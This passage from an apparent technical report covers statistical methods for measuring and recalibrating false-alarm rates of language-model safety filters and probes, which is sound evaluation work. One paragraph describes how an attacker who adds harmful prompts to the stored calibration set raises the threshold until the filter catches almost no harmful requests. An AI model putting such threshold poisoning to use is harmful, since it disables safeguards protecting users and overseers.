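Few developers would reuse a base model's probe on a chat model, so the second phase is the better guide to routine updates. Even there, one of the two large rises involved a base model, and in both the input format changed along with the model. When the researchers had the probes read only the last position of the prompt, no update in the second phase doubled the rate, so the number of failures depends a lot on the set-up. Still, the experiment shows that a public update can change the rate severalfold even when the filter stays the same.

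Safety training seems to push the false alarm rate further above its target than general training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on three datasets, two about safety and one of general instructions. With general instructions, the worst average rate at any layer was about 1.6 times the target in the shortest run. With the safety datasets, it was 21 and 34 times the target. They suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards what the probe classifies as harmful. Each result comes from a single training run, and one of the safety datasets overlapped with the test prompts.

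### Why AUROC missed the change

Many papers summarise a filter by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. In the Mistral example with 15.12% false alarms, AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911, the largest change in any of the 18 comparisons.

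An update can change a filter's false alarm rate without changing its AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the blocking threshold is a fixed number. Suppose a filter's benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its harmful scores follow the same curve centred on 2. Its AUROC is 0.92. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the order is unchanged and AUROC is still 0.92, but many more benign requests now score above the old threshold.

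| False-positive rate before | After adding 1.3 to every score | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.5% | 7 times |
| 1% | 15.2% | 15 times |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 37 times |

Under a simple shift in scores, the filter's detection rate at the 1% setting would rise from 37% to 83%. The real probe's rate rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, so a simple shift describes that case quite well. Across 63 comparisons in the second phase, predictions based only on the change in the mean and spread of the benign scores were within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for predictions based on a shift alone.

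The same shift in scores raises the false alarm rate by a larger factor when the target rate is lower, because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end. The experiment is consistent with this, with ten large rises at a 1% target and five at 5%. Shire and Kim did not test 0.1%, the level Anthropic used on WildChat.

AUROC can also barely move when a change affects only a few requests. Suppose 1% of benign requests, all on one subject, jump from the bottom of the ranking to the top. AUROC falls by 0.01, which most people would ignore. If the false-positive rate was 0.1%, it is now 1.1%, eleven times as high.

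One version of DonkeyRail, a real filter, had an AUROC of 0.998 on its original test data and flagged 1.9% of the benign replies. At the same threshold, it flagged 36% of GPT-6 Luna's legitimate replies and 51% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. AUROC is useful for choosing between filters, but to find the false alarm rate, a developer has to count false alarms at the threshold in use.

### Resetting the threshold on stored prompts

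To correct the threshold after a model update, the developer runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and takes the same quantile of the new scores. The prompts are already known to be benign, so they need no new labels. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's experiment, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine comparisons. Those figures are averages over many reshuffles, however, and a single reset on 1,000 prompts with a 1% target could easily give a true rate of 0.6% or 1.5%.

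Counting flags on the stored prompts also shows whether a reset is needed. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly indicated no such change in 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 2% of the cases with such a change.

The repair has four main limits. First, the developer must have kept the prompts themselves, because the old scores can't be used for a new model. Deletion rules like Uber's can make it impossible to keep prompts from real traffic.

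The stored calibration prompts must also resemble what users send. Resetting the threshold corrects only for a change in the model, so if the prompts never represented the product's users, or if users' requests have changed since, the new threshold will be wrong for the same reason as the old one.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. For the Mistral probe, detection was 39.6% before the model update and 35.1% after the reset. On a second dataset, it fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. If the new model separates harmful from benign prompts less clearly near the threshold, the developer has to retrain the probe or accept more misses.

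An attacker who can add to the stored prompts can make the filter miss almost all harmful prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with the harmful ones that the probe scored highest. These became the ten highest scores, so the threshold rose above the score of every benign prompt, and the filter then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

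Using live traffic instead of stored prompts avoids the storage problem but has a similar weakness. If the old threshold flagged the top 2% of all traffic, for example, a developer could set the new one to flag the same share. This works if the proportion of harmful requests stays constant. When the researchers raised that proportion from 1% before the update to 5% after it, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probes caught only about a fifth to a third of harmful prompts. Under this rule, a wave of attacks raises the threshold and makes the filter more permissive.

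## How many examples it takes to confirm a very low rate

A filter that flags none of 1,000 benign requests may still have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because a filter with that rate would flag none of them 37% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates between 0.036% and 0.073% on production traffic, and confirming a rate that low before release takes thousands of requests.

### The rule of three

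Suppose a filter flags each benign request with probability *p*, and the result for one request has no bearing on the next. The chance of no false alarms in *n* requests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A higher rate makes a clean result less likely, so we can look for the rate at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a filter's false alarm rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent benign requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 benign requests without a false alarm, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%.

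Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule of three in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. Depending on the number of operations, the upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. The rule works even for small samples. For 20 patients, it gives an upper limit of 15%, compared with 14% from the exact calculation.

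A false alarm rate of almost zero can be much worse than a rate of zero. *The First Positive* discusses a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never raises a false alarm, every positive result is correct, but if it raises one for every 13,000 healthy people tested, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

The next table extends the calculation to test runs with a few false alarms. It shows roughly how many benign requests a developer must test to be 95% confident that the rate is below each limit.

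| Limit | No false alarms | 1 false alarm | 2 false alarms | 5 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 | 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 | 10,500 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,490 | 12,600 | 21,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 105,000 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews eight public test suites. The largest has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to show that a rate is at most 0.1%, even with a clean result.

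A filter also needs a true rate far below the limit to have a good chance of raising no false alarms in the test. At a rate of exactly 0.05%, a filter raises three false alarms in 6,000 requests on average and has only a 5% chance of raising none. For an 80% chance of raising none, its rate would have to be about 0.004%. A developer who expects a rate only slightly below the limit should therefore plan a larger test that allows for some false alarms.

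### Three ways to compute an interval

When a test does produce false alarms, developers usually report the rate with a 95% confidence interval. There are three common ways to calculate one:

- The normal interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the observed rate.
- The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error computed from the possible true rate.
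- The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which so few false alarms would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which so many would.

The table compares them on three real results. The first is from *BACGUARD*, which describes a program that blocks requests to a web application for data the user has no right to see. The same statistics apply to this program as to a chat filter. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports one false alarm on 238 benign items. Min and colleagues report that Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts.

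| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACGUARD, 0 of 1,732 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.22% | 0% to 0.21% |
| COGNIT-Guard, 1 of 238 | −0.40% to 1.24% | 0.07% to 2.34% | 0.01% to 2.32% |
| Llama Guard, 22 of 1,000 | 1.29% to 3.11% | 1.46% to 3.31% | 1.38% to 3.31% |

With 22 false alarms, all three methods give similar answers. With one false alarm, the normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is far below those of the other two methods. With no false alarms, the normal interval has zero width, which would wrongly imply that 1,732 requests are enough to prove the filter never raises a false alarm.

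*BACGUARD* reports an upper bound of 0.22%, while the rule of three gives 3/1,732, or 0.17%. Most of the gap comes from how the two methods divide the 5% chance of error. The rule of three puts all of it at the upper end. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end, even though the lower end can't go below zero here. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025 gives about 3.7/*n*, or 0.21%. The rest comes from the Wilson formula, which *BACGUARD* uses for its other intervals. With no false alarms, the formula's upper limit is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), or 0.22%.

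Both figures are valid. A developer who only wants to show that the rate is below a limit can use the one-sided 0.17%, but should calculate it exactly. A one-sided Wilson bound would be 0.16%, and a filter with that rate would produce a clean result 6.7% of the time, more than the intended 5%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that normal intervals work well for evaluations with thousands of examples but fail on small ones. For very low rates, the number of false alarms matters more than the number of examples. Suppose a filter has a true false alarm rate of 0.01% and the developer tests 10,000 requests. The expected number of false alarms is one, but 37% of the time there will be none, and the normal interval will run from zero to zero. As a result, the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai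 and DasGupta, 2001) warns that textbook advice on when the normal interval is safe can't be trusted. For small samples, it recommends the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian.

Bootstrapping, another popular method, has the same problem. It draws new samples at random from the observed results, and if those contain no false alarms, neither will any of the new samples. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests filters on instructions for robots and gives bootstrap intervals for most of its flag rates. Where a filter flagged none of 51 instructions, it reports separately that the true rate could be as high as 7%.

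Using an upper limit as a best guess can distort later decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the data with what is already known, and points out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers. For example, after 3,000 requests without a false alarm, a Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely gets an average estimate of 0.033%. One who starts from the Jeffreys assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, gets 0.017%. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%, so a developer who uses that limit in a cost forecast may plan for several times as many false alarms as will occur.

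These calculations require the number of flags and the number of queries. Cunningham and colleagues give their final system's rate as 0.05% but don't report how many queries it covers. The interval would run from 0.016% to 0.117% if the rate came from 5 flags in 10,000 queries, but only from 0.046% to 0.055% if it came from 500 in a million. A month of traffic probably contained far more than a million queries, in which case chance error hardly matters. Missing counts are common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examined nine documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both exact counts behind a rate of harmful answers.

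### Telling 0.05% from 0.1%

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new filter has halved the false-positive rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and tests the old and new filters on separate samples. The test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Each filter then needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

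requests, which comes to about 47,000. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives 4,670 per model, so events a tenth as common require ten times as many requests. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest would detect even that larger drop only about 15% of the time.

Testing a single filter against a fixed limit is easier. A developer can run the filter on about 19,400 benign requests and pass it if it raises 12 or fewer false alarms. A filter with a real false alarm rate of 0.05% will pass 82% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% will pass 5% of the time.

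Small differences between published rates are much harder to confirm. Two of the Anthropic systems had production rates of 0.038% and 0.036%. Telling those rates apart with the same power would take about 14.5 million requests per system.

### Before and after on the same conversations

Anthropic called the 19 extra refusals from its 2025 filter statistically insignificant, but it calculated its published error bars as if the refusal rates with and without the filter came from separate samples. Both rates came from the same 5,000 conversations, and ignoring this discards most of the evidence.

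Suppose the model alone refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations and the system with the filter refused 119. If these were separate samples, the difference would be 0.38 percentage points, plus or minus 0.57. That range includes zero because one sample might have contained more sensitive conversations than the other, which can't happen when both systems are tested on the same conversations.

A paired test removes this source of error. The usual one, McNemar's test, counts only the conversations whose outcome changed between the two runs. If the filter had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The table shows three ways to get a net rise of 19.

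| Answered before, refused after | Refused before, answered after | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the filter has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 0.0004% |
| 29 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 52 | 33 | 5% |

The first row applies if the researchers ran the filter on stored answers, since a filter can't turn a refusal into an answer. The other two could occur if the model wrote new answers for the second run, because it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. The rise would be statistically insignificant only if at least 33 conversations had changed from a refusal to an answer.

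Sharma and colleagues did count changes this way in their chemistry test, where 34 of the 1,000 conversations went from answered to blocked.

A filter is expected to block something, so the size of the increase is more useful to a developer for planning than its statistical significance. If all 19 changes on general traffic were in the same direction, the 95% interval for the increase is 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

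*COGNIT-Guard* also uses a test meant for separate samples to compare an untuned model with the finished filter on the same 238 benign items. The untuned model raised 85 false alarms and the finished filter raised one. A paired test would lead to the same conclusion, because at least 84 items changed from flagged to allowed and at most one changed the other way.

Pairing also reduces the number of requests a developer has to collect. Suppose that on 100,000 requests the old filter raises 100 false alarms and the new one raises 50, of which 40 are on requests the old filter also flagged. The filters then disagree on only 70 requests. With that much overlap, running about 22,000 requests through both filters gives the same statistical power as running 47,000 separate requests through each.

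### Near-duplicates and repeated users

All of these sample sizes assume that requests are independent, but prompts written from one template, as in Xiao's email experiment, are not.

The standard correction is the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of requests in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the total number of requests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of 25 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 6,000 requests carry about as much information as 1,765 independent ones. If the filter flags none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.17%, compared with 0.05% if all 6,000 were independent.

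*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that this shortcut is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the false alarm rate vary from group to group. For these 6,000 prompts, the beta-binomial limit is about 0.10%, lower than the shortcut's limit but still twice the uncorrected limit. The developer can't estimate *ρ* from a run with no false alarms, so it has to come from an older filter or from the same filter at a lower threshold. The most cautious choice is to set *ρ* to 1 and count only the 240 groups, which gives a limit of about 1.2%.

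In *BACGUARD*'s main test, the version of the guard that relies mostly on fixed rules raised no false alarms in 810 decisions on benign requests, and the paper gives an upper limit of 0.5% for the false alarm rate. The 810 decisions came from 27 requests, each repeated 30 times. Fixed rules give the same answer every time, so the repeats add almost no information. No false alarms on 27 different requests is compatible with a rate of 10%. The paper acknowledges that its intervals show how consistent the guard is, not how well it generalises.

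Real traffic is grouped by user, and some users send far more requests than others, so the average number of requests per user gives too low a design effect. Suppose 990 people send 5 requests each and 10 people send 500 each. The average is about 10, which gives a design effect of 1.9 when *ρ* is 0.1. But half of the requests come from the ten heavy users. The group size should be averaged over requests instead of users, which gives 254 and a design effect of 26. The 9,950 requests then provide as much information as fewer than 400 independent ones. If one of the heavy users is a toxicologist, that person could account for most of the false alarms. A developer can allow for this by bootstrapping whole users instead of single requests, provided there are enough false alarms to resample.

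### Looking more than once

Each entry in the first table of this section assumes a test of a fixed size. A developer might instead test 3,000 requests, extend the test to 4,740 after one false alarm and to 6,300 after a second, and stop as soon as the result supports a limit of 0.1%. Although each step looks valid by itself, a filter with a real rate of exactly 0.1% gets five chances to pass if the developer is willing to continue until the fourth false alarm. Its overall probability of passing is then about 12% instead of 5%.

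The simplest remedy is to decide the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With five looks at 1% each, the first look needs 4,600 requests without a false alarm instead of 3,000.

Testing many versions of a filter has a similar effect. If 20 versions all have a real rate of 0.1% and make unrelated mistakes, there is a 64% chance that at least one handles 3,000 requests without a false alarm. The developer will probably choose that version, so its clean result is weak evidence. Training a filter to fix its mistakes on a test set and then retesting it on that set is worse, because the second result doesn't reliably show how the filter will handle new requests. In either case, the developer needs a fresh set of requests for the final measurement.

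### When the labels are wrong

At very low rates, a few mislabelled requests can produce more flags than the real false alarms do. Suppose a test set has 100,000 requests labelled benign, but 100 of them (0.1%) are harmful. The filter has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and catches 80% of harmful requests, so it raises about 50 false alarms and correctly flags 80 of the mislabelled requests. The developer counts all 130 flags as false alarms and reports a rate of 0.13%, more than two and a half times the true rate.

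Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction:

true share = (share testing positive − false-positive rate) / (share of sick people the test catches − false-positive rate)

Here the false-positive rate is the unknown, so the developer solves the same equation for it. Write *a* for the share of the set that the filter flags, *m* for the share that is mislabelled and *d* for the share of harmful requests that the filter catches. Then

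false-positive rate = (*a* − *m* × *d*) / (1 − *m*)

which in the example is (0.13% − 0.1% × 80%) / 99.9%, or 0.05%. The formula recovers the right answer, but only if the developer knows *m* very precisely. If the developer believes that 0.05% of the set is mislabelled, the corrected rate is 0.09%. With 0.15% it is 0.01%, and with 0.17% it is negative.

Finding *m* to within 0.02 percentage points would require relabelling about 49,000 of the 100,000 requests. Reading the 130 flagged requests is far easier. Even if the readers get one in ten of those wrong, they will correctly identify about 45 of the 50 false alarms and mistakenly count 8 harmful requests as false alarms. Their total would be 53, a rate of 0.053%.

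Reading the flagged requests won't reveal benign requests that labellers wrongly removed as dangerous. Suppose they removed 50 such requests, and the filter would have flagged all 50. If the real rate is 0.1%, the measured rate would be only about 0.05%, because half of the false alarms are missing from the set. A developer can guard against this by keeping the discarded requests, running the filter on them too and having a second person read any that it flags.

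### Getting more from each label

The sample sizes in this section count the requests that the filter scores. With raw chat logs, people need to read only the requests it flags. If a filter flags 160 of 200,000 logged requests, and people label those 160 and find that 100 are benign, the false-positive rate is about 0.05%, with an interval from 0.041% to 0.061%.

Readers can also check a random sample of the flags. Suppose the filter flags 8,000 of 10 million requests, or 0.08%. If readers check 400 of the flagged requests and find 250 benign, the false-positive rate is 62.5% of 0.08%, or 0.05%, with an interval of 0.046% to 0.054%.

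If each test request takes a lot of work, for example because a specialist has to write or check it, the developer should use stratified sampling, collecting more requests in the subjects that contribute most to the uncertainty. In the invented filter used earlier to explain reweighting, biology made up 3% of traffic and had 20% of its requests flagged, coding made up 40% with 0.1% flagged, and chat made up 57% with 0.01% flagged. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about 300 on biology and give an overall rate of 0.65%, plus or minus 0.16 points. The most efficient split gives each subject a number of requests proportional to its share of traffic times √(*f*(1 − *f*)), where *f* is its false-positive rate. Here that is about 1,900 chat requests, 4,200 coding requests and 3,900 biology requests, which reduces the margin of error to 0.06 points. A random sample would need about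 70,000 requests to be as precise.

The developer has to guess the rates to choose this split, and a wrong guess can leave a subject with too few requests. The 1,900 chat requests will probably produce no false alarms, but that result would be compatible with a chat rate of up to 0.16%. Since chat is 57% of traffic, a rate that high would add 0.09 percentage points to the overall rate, which is more than the calculated error.

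When the developer hasn't yet decided where to set the threshold, labels near it are the most useful. In the next example, a filter scores one million logged requests. Readers check every request that scores 0.5 or more, and a random tenth of those that score between 0.3 and 0.5.

| Score | Requests | Read | Benign among those read | Estimated benign total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 300 | 300 | 60 | 60 |
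| 0.5 to 0.8 | 700 | 700 | 490 | 490 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 4,000 | 400 | 380 | 3,800 |

With 1,400 labels, the developer can estimate the false-positive rate as 0.006% at a threshold of 0.8, 0.055% at 0.5 and 0.435% at 0.3. Each benign request from the bottom row counts ten times because readers saw only a tenth of that group. Without that weighting, the estimate at 0.3 would be 0.093% instead of 0.435%.

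### A large sample of the wrong requests

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses an extreme case to show why more data can't make up for a test set that differs from real traffic, and the same reasoning applies to false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags only one kind of harmless request, which is almost absent from the test set but makes up nearly all real traffic. The filter can produce no false alarms on a test of almost any size and still fail most of its users. Without some reason to think the test set resembles real traffic, a test with no false alarms places no limit on the false alarm rate in deployment.

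Even a small group missing from the test set can push the true rate above the estimated limit. Suppose a test on 30,000 English requests produces no false alarms, which seems to put the rate below 0.01%. If 1% of real requests are in Welsh and the filter wrongly flags one in twenty of those, Welsh requests alone add 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

The 0.22% bound in *BACGUARD* comes from 1,732 requests sent by a program that imitated users with different roles in three web applications. The bound doesn't cover the parts of the applications that only the automated browser reached. Ten times as many scripted requests with no false alarms would have lowered the bound to 0.02%, even if none of them reached those parts. The paper also mentions a browser session of 40 requests, but 40 requests with no false alarms can't rule out a rate of 7%. *BACGUARD* concludes that a fuller evaluation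 needs real production traffic, especially for rare legitimate requests.

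## What a low rate means at scale, in alarms and in costs

A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.05% flags one benign request in 2,000. Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a day, one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. Each day, the filter flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests and about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 benign ones. Its precision is 90 / 5,090, or about 1.8%, which means about one flag in 57 is correct.

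### Precision from Bayes' theorem

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, as before, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Precision is the share of all requests that are harmful and flagged, divided by the flag rate. In the example, this is 0.0009% / 0.0509%, or 1.8%. The number of requests cancels out, so a product with a thousandth of the traffic would have the same precision and about five false alarms a day.

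The same formula can give the number of correct flags for each false alarm:

correct flags / false alarms = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d* / *f*

The last fraction, *d* / *f*, is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the filter flags a harmful request than a benign one. Here it is 90% / 0.05% = 1,800. That is a very good filter, but benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 99,999 to 1. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which is about tools that predict violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half of its flags to be right. At the base rate of 1 in 100,000 used here, the ratio would have to be at least 99,999.

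The filter in the example would need a false-positive rate of 0.0009%, about 1/55 of its present rate, to reach that ratio while still catching 90% of harmful requests. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate before release would take about 333,000 benign requests without a false alarm. Better detection would hardly help, since catching every harmful request would raise the filter's precision only to 2.0%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.5%.

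Precision figures from test sets can therefore be very misleading. This filter would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set that is half harmful and half benign. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, warns about this and also reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that monitor AI systems, recalculates precision for a base rate that fits the intended use.

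### An unknown base rate

Before release, nobody knows how many harmful requests a product will attract. The next table changes only the base rate.

| Harmful requests | Caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 4,995 | 64% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes with the base rate, so a developer can forecast it without knowing that rate. But precision ranges from almost zero to nearly two-thirds. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which discusses defences against AI-assisted fraud, recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, and separately for types of request whose base rates differ.

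An older product's flag rate can narrow the range of estimates for how many requests are harmful, because the filter can't catch more harmful requests than it flags in total. If a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.05% of all traffic, at most one request in 1,800 is harmful. This limit depends on an estimate of the detection rate, which usually comes from attacks that testers wrote. A more capable model may also attract more attackers.

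Precision can also look perfect when a test finds no false alarms, so *SITO* calculates a lower limit on precision from the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. A test of 30,000 benign requests with no false alarms is compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day in the example. Precision could then be as low as 8%, even if the detection rate were known to be exactly 90%.

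### Axelsson's argument and the replies to it

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered programs that search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson assumes a small network with a million log records a day and two break-ins that affect ten records each. This gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000, close to the one in the example.

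If the program detects every break-in and raises a false alarm on 1 record in 100,000, then 66% of its alarms are genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure is 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such programs more than their ability to recognise break-ins does.

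The argument also depends on how people react to alarms. Axelsson assumed that a single security officer with other work to do would soon ignore a system that was usually wrong. The evidence came from studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Nobody had done such studies on intrusion detection.

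Axelsson compared the target of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Programs that flagged anything unusual had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while some that looked for known attacks came close to the target. But Axelsson suspected that one major test had been too easy, because its organisers had varied the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic. The test would therefore not have revealed whether a program defined normal activity too narrowly. Benign test sets for safety filters can have the same weakness.

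One option is to wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which set the length of that wait, because acting on every alarm is too costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless.

A second flag can be strong evidence that a user is an attacker. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and the filter checks two requests from every user. It flags both of an attacker's requests 81% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it flags both of an honest user's requests only once in 4 million. The probability that a user with two flags is an attacker is then 97%. But if an honest user who sets off the filter once has a 10% chance of doing so again, perhaps because they work in toxicology, the probability is only 14%. Waiting for a second flag also gives an attacker more time, which may be unacceptable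 if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

Another reply is to check only the requests where harm is likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the requests checked. It also notes that the acceptable precision depends on the cost of the intervention, so more false alarms can be acceptable when an alarm prompts a phone call before a large bank transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

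The strongest reply to Axelsson's argument is that a filter that blocks requests automatically avoids the cost of having an officer read each alarm. The argument applies fully only when people must act on the flags. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of the 5,090 daily flags in the example, they would need 170 hours a day, or about 21 full-time people. They would spend nearly two hours for each harmful request they found.

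### From requests to users

Someone who sends many requests has many chances of a false alarm. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* benign requests is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At a rate of 0.05%, this gives:

| Requests | Average number of false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 92% |

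To keep the chance for someone who sends 200 requests below 1%, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.005%.

In practice, however, false alarms cluster on particular users. Suppose 10,000 honest users send 200 requests each, and the filter raises about 1,000 false alarms. The table shows three ways those alarms could be distributed among the users.

| False-positive rate for each user | Users with at least one false alarm | Average for each affected user |
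|---|---|---|
| 0.05% for everyone | 952 (9.5%) | 1 |
| 0.01% for most, 8% for 50 specialists | 247 (2.5%) | 4 |
| 0% for most, 10% for 50 specialists | 50 (0.5%) | 20 |

The second row is probably the most realistic. Nearly 98% of users see no false alarms, about 2% see one, and the 50 specialists see an average of 16 each. All three rows have the same overall rate of 0.05%.

Most benign test sets consist of separate prompts, so they can't reveal this pattern. To see it, a developer needs logs that show which requests came from the same person. Without such logs, the best substitute is a separate false alarm rate for each profession or subject, which the developer can use to estimate how the filter would affect someone who works on that subject every day.

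### Long agent tasks and two-stage filters

An agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one task, and the filter may check every call. At a false alarm rate of 0.05% per call, a task with 1,000 calls has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm is also worse here than in a chat, because a block near the end of a task can waste hours of work.

If a false alarm forces the agent to start over, finishing a task of *n* calls takes an average of ((1 − *f*)⁻ⁿ − 1) / *f* calls. That is about 1,300 calls for a 1,000-call task and about 22,400 for a 5,000-call task. Saving the agent's progress would avoid most of the repetition.

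These figures again assume independent mistakes. An agent usually sends the model a growing record of the task, including the files it has read. If one file contains the genome of a harmless virus, the filter may check it again at every later step. Most tasks would then finish without interruption, while some would fail on every attempt. A test set of short, separate requests would miss both problems. The developer should replay whole tasks and measure the share that the filter interrupts.

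A two-stage filter can reduce false alarms because it blocks a request only if both stages flag it. If the first stage flags 5% of benign requests and the second flags 1% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 5% × 1% = 0.05%. In the example, the second stage would release about 495,000 benign requests a day that the first had flagged. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful requests it sees, the pair catches about 90%.

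The two stages together produce far fewer false alarms than the first stage alone, but they may produce only slightly fewer than the second alone. If the second stage alone would have flagged 0.06% of benign requests, adding the first stage removes only one false alarm in six and mainly saves computing power. The gain is larger when the stages make different mistakes. In Anthropic's two-stage system, for instance, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores on attacks agreed less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores agreed with each other. They did not report the same comparison for benign requests.

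Averaging can also help with long answers. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is less likely to stop an answer.

### Apple's estimate for scanning photos

In August 2021, Apple planned to look for known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud. It published its estimate of the false alarm rate before release, in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021). Like a language-model filter, the system had to find rare harm in a vast amount of harmless material.

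A program called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code meant to stay the same if someone resized or cropped the photo. The user's device would compare the code with the codes of known illegal images, using encryption that hid the result. Apple could examine the matching photos only after an account had reached a set number of matches. A second program would then check them before human reviewers did, and the reviewers could close the account and report the user to a child safety organisation.

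| Apple's test or assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| False matches in 100 million ordinary photos | 3 |
| False matches in about 500,000 pornographic photos of adults | 0 |
| Assumed rate of false matches | 1 in 1 million photos |
| Matches needed before Apple could examine any | 30 |
| Target for the chance of wrongly flagging a given account | Less than 1 in 1 trillion |

Apple described the assumed rate as two orders of magnitude more cautious than the measured one. It was actually 33 times as high, which is still a generous allowance for chance, since the 95% interval for 3 in 100 million goes up to about 9 in 100 million. But the test on adult pornography, which may resemble the illegal images more than ordinary photos do, was much too small to support the assumption, because zero matches in 500,000 photos are compatible with a rate of 6 in a million.

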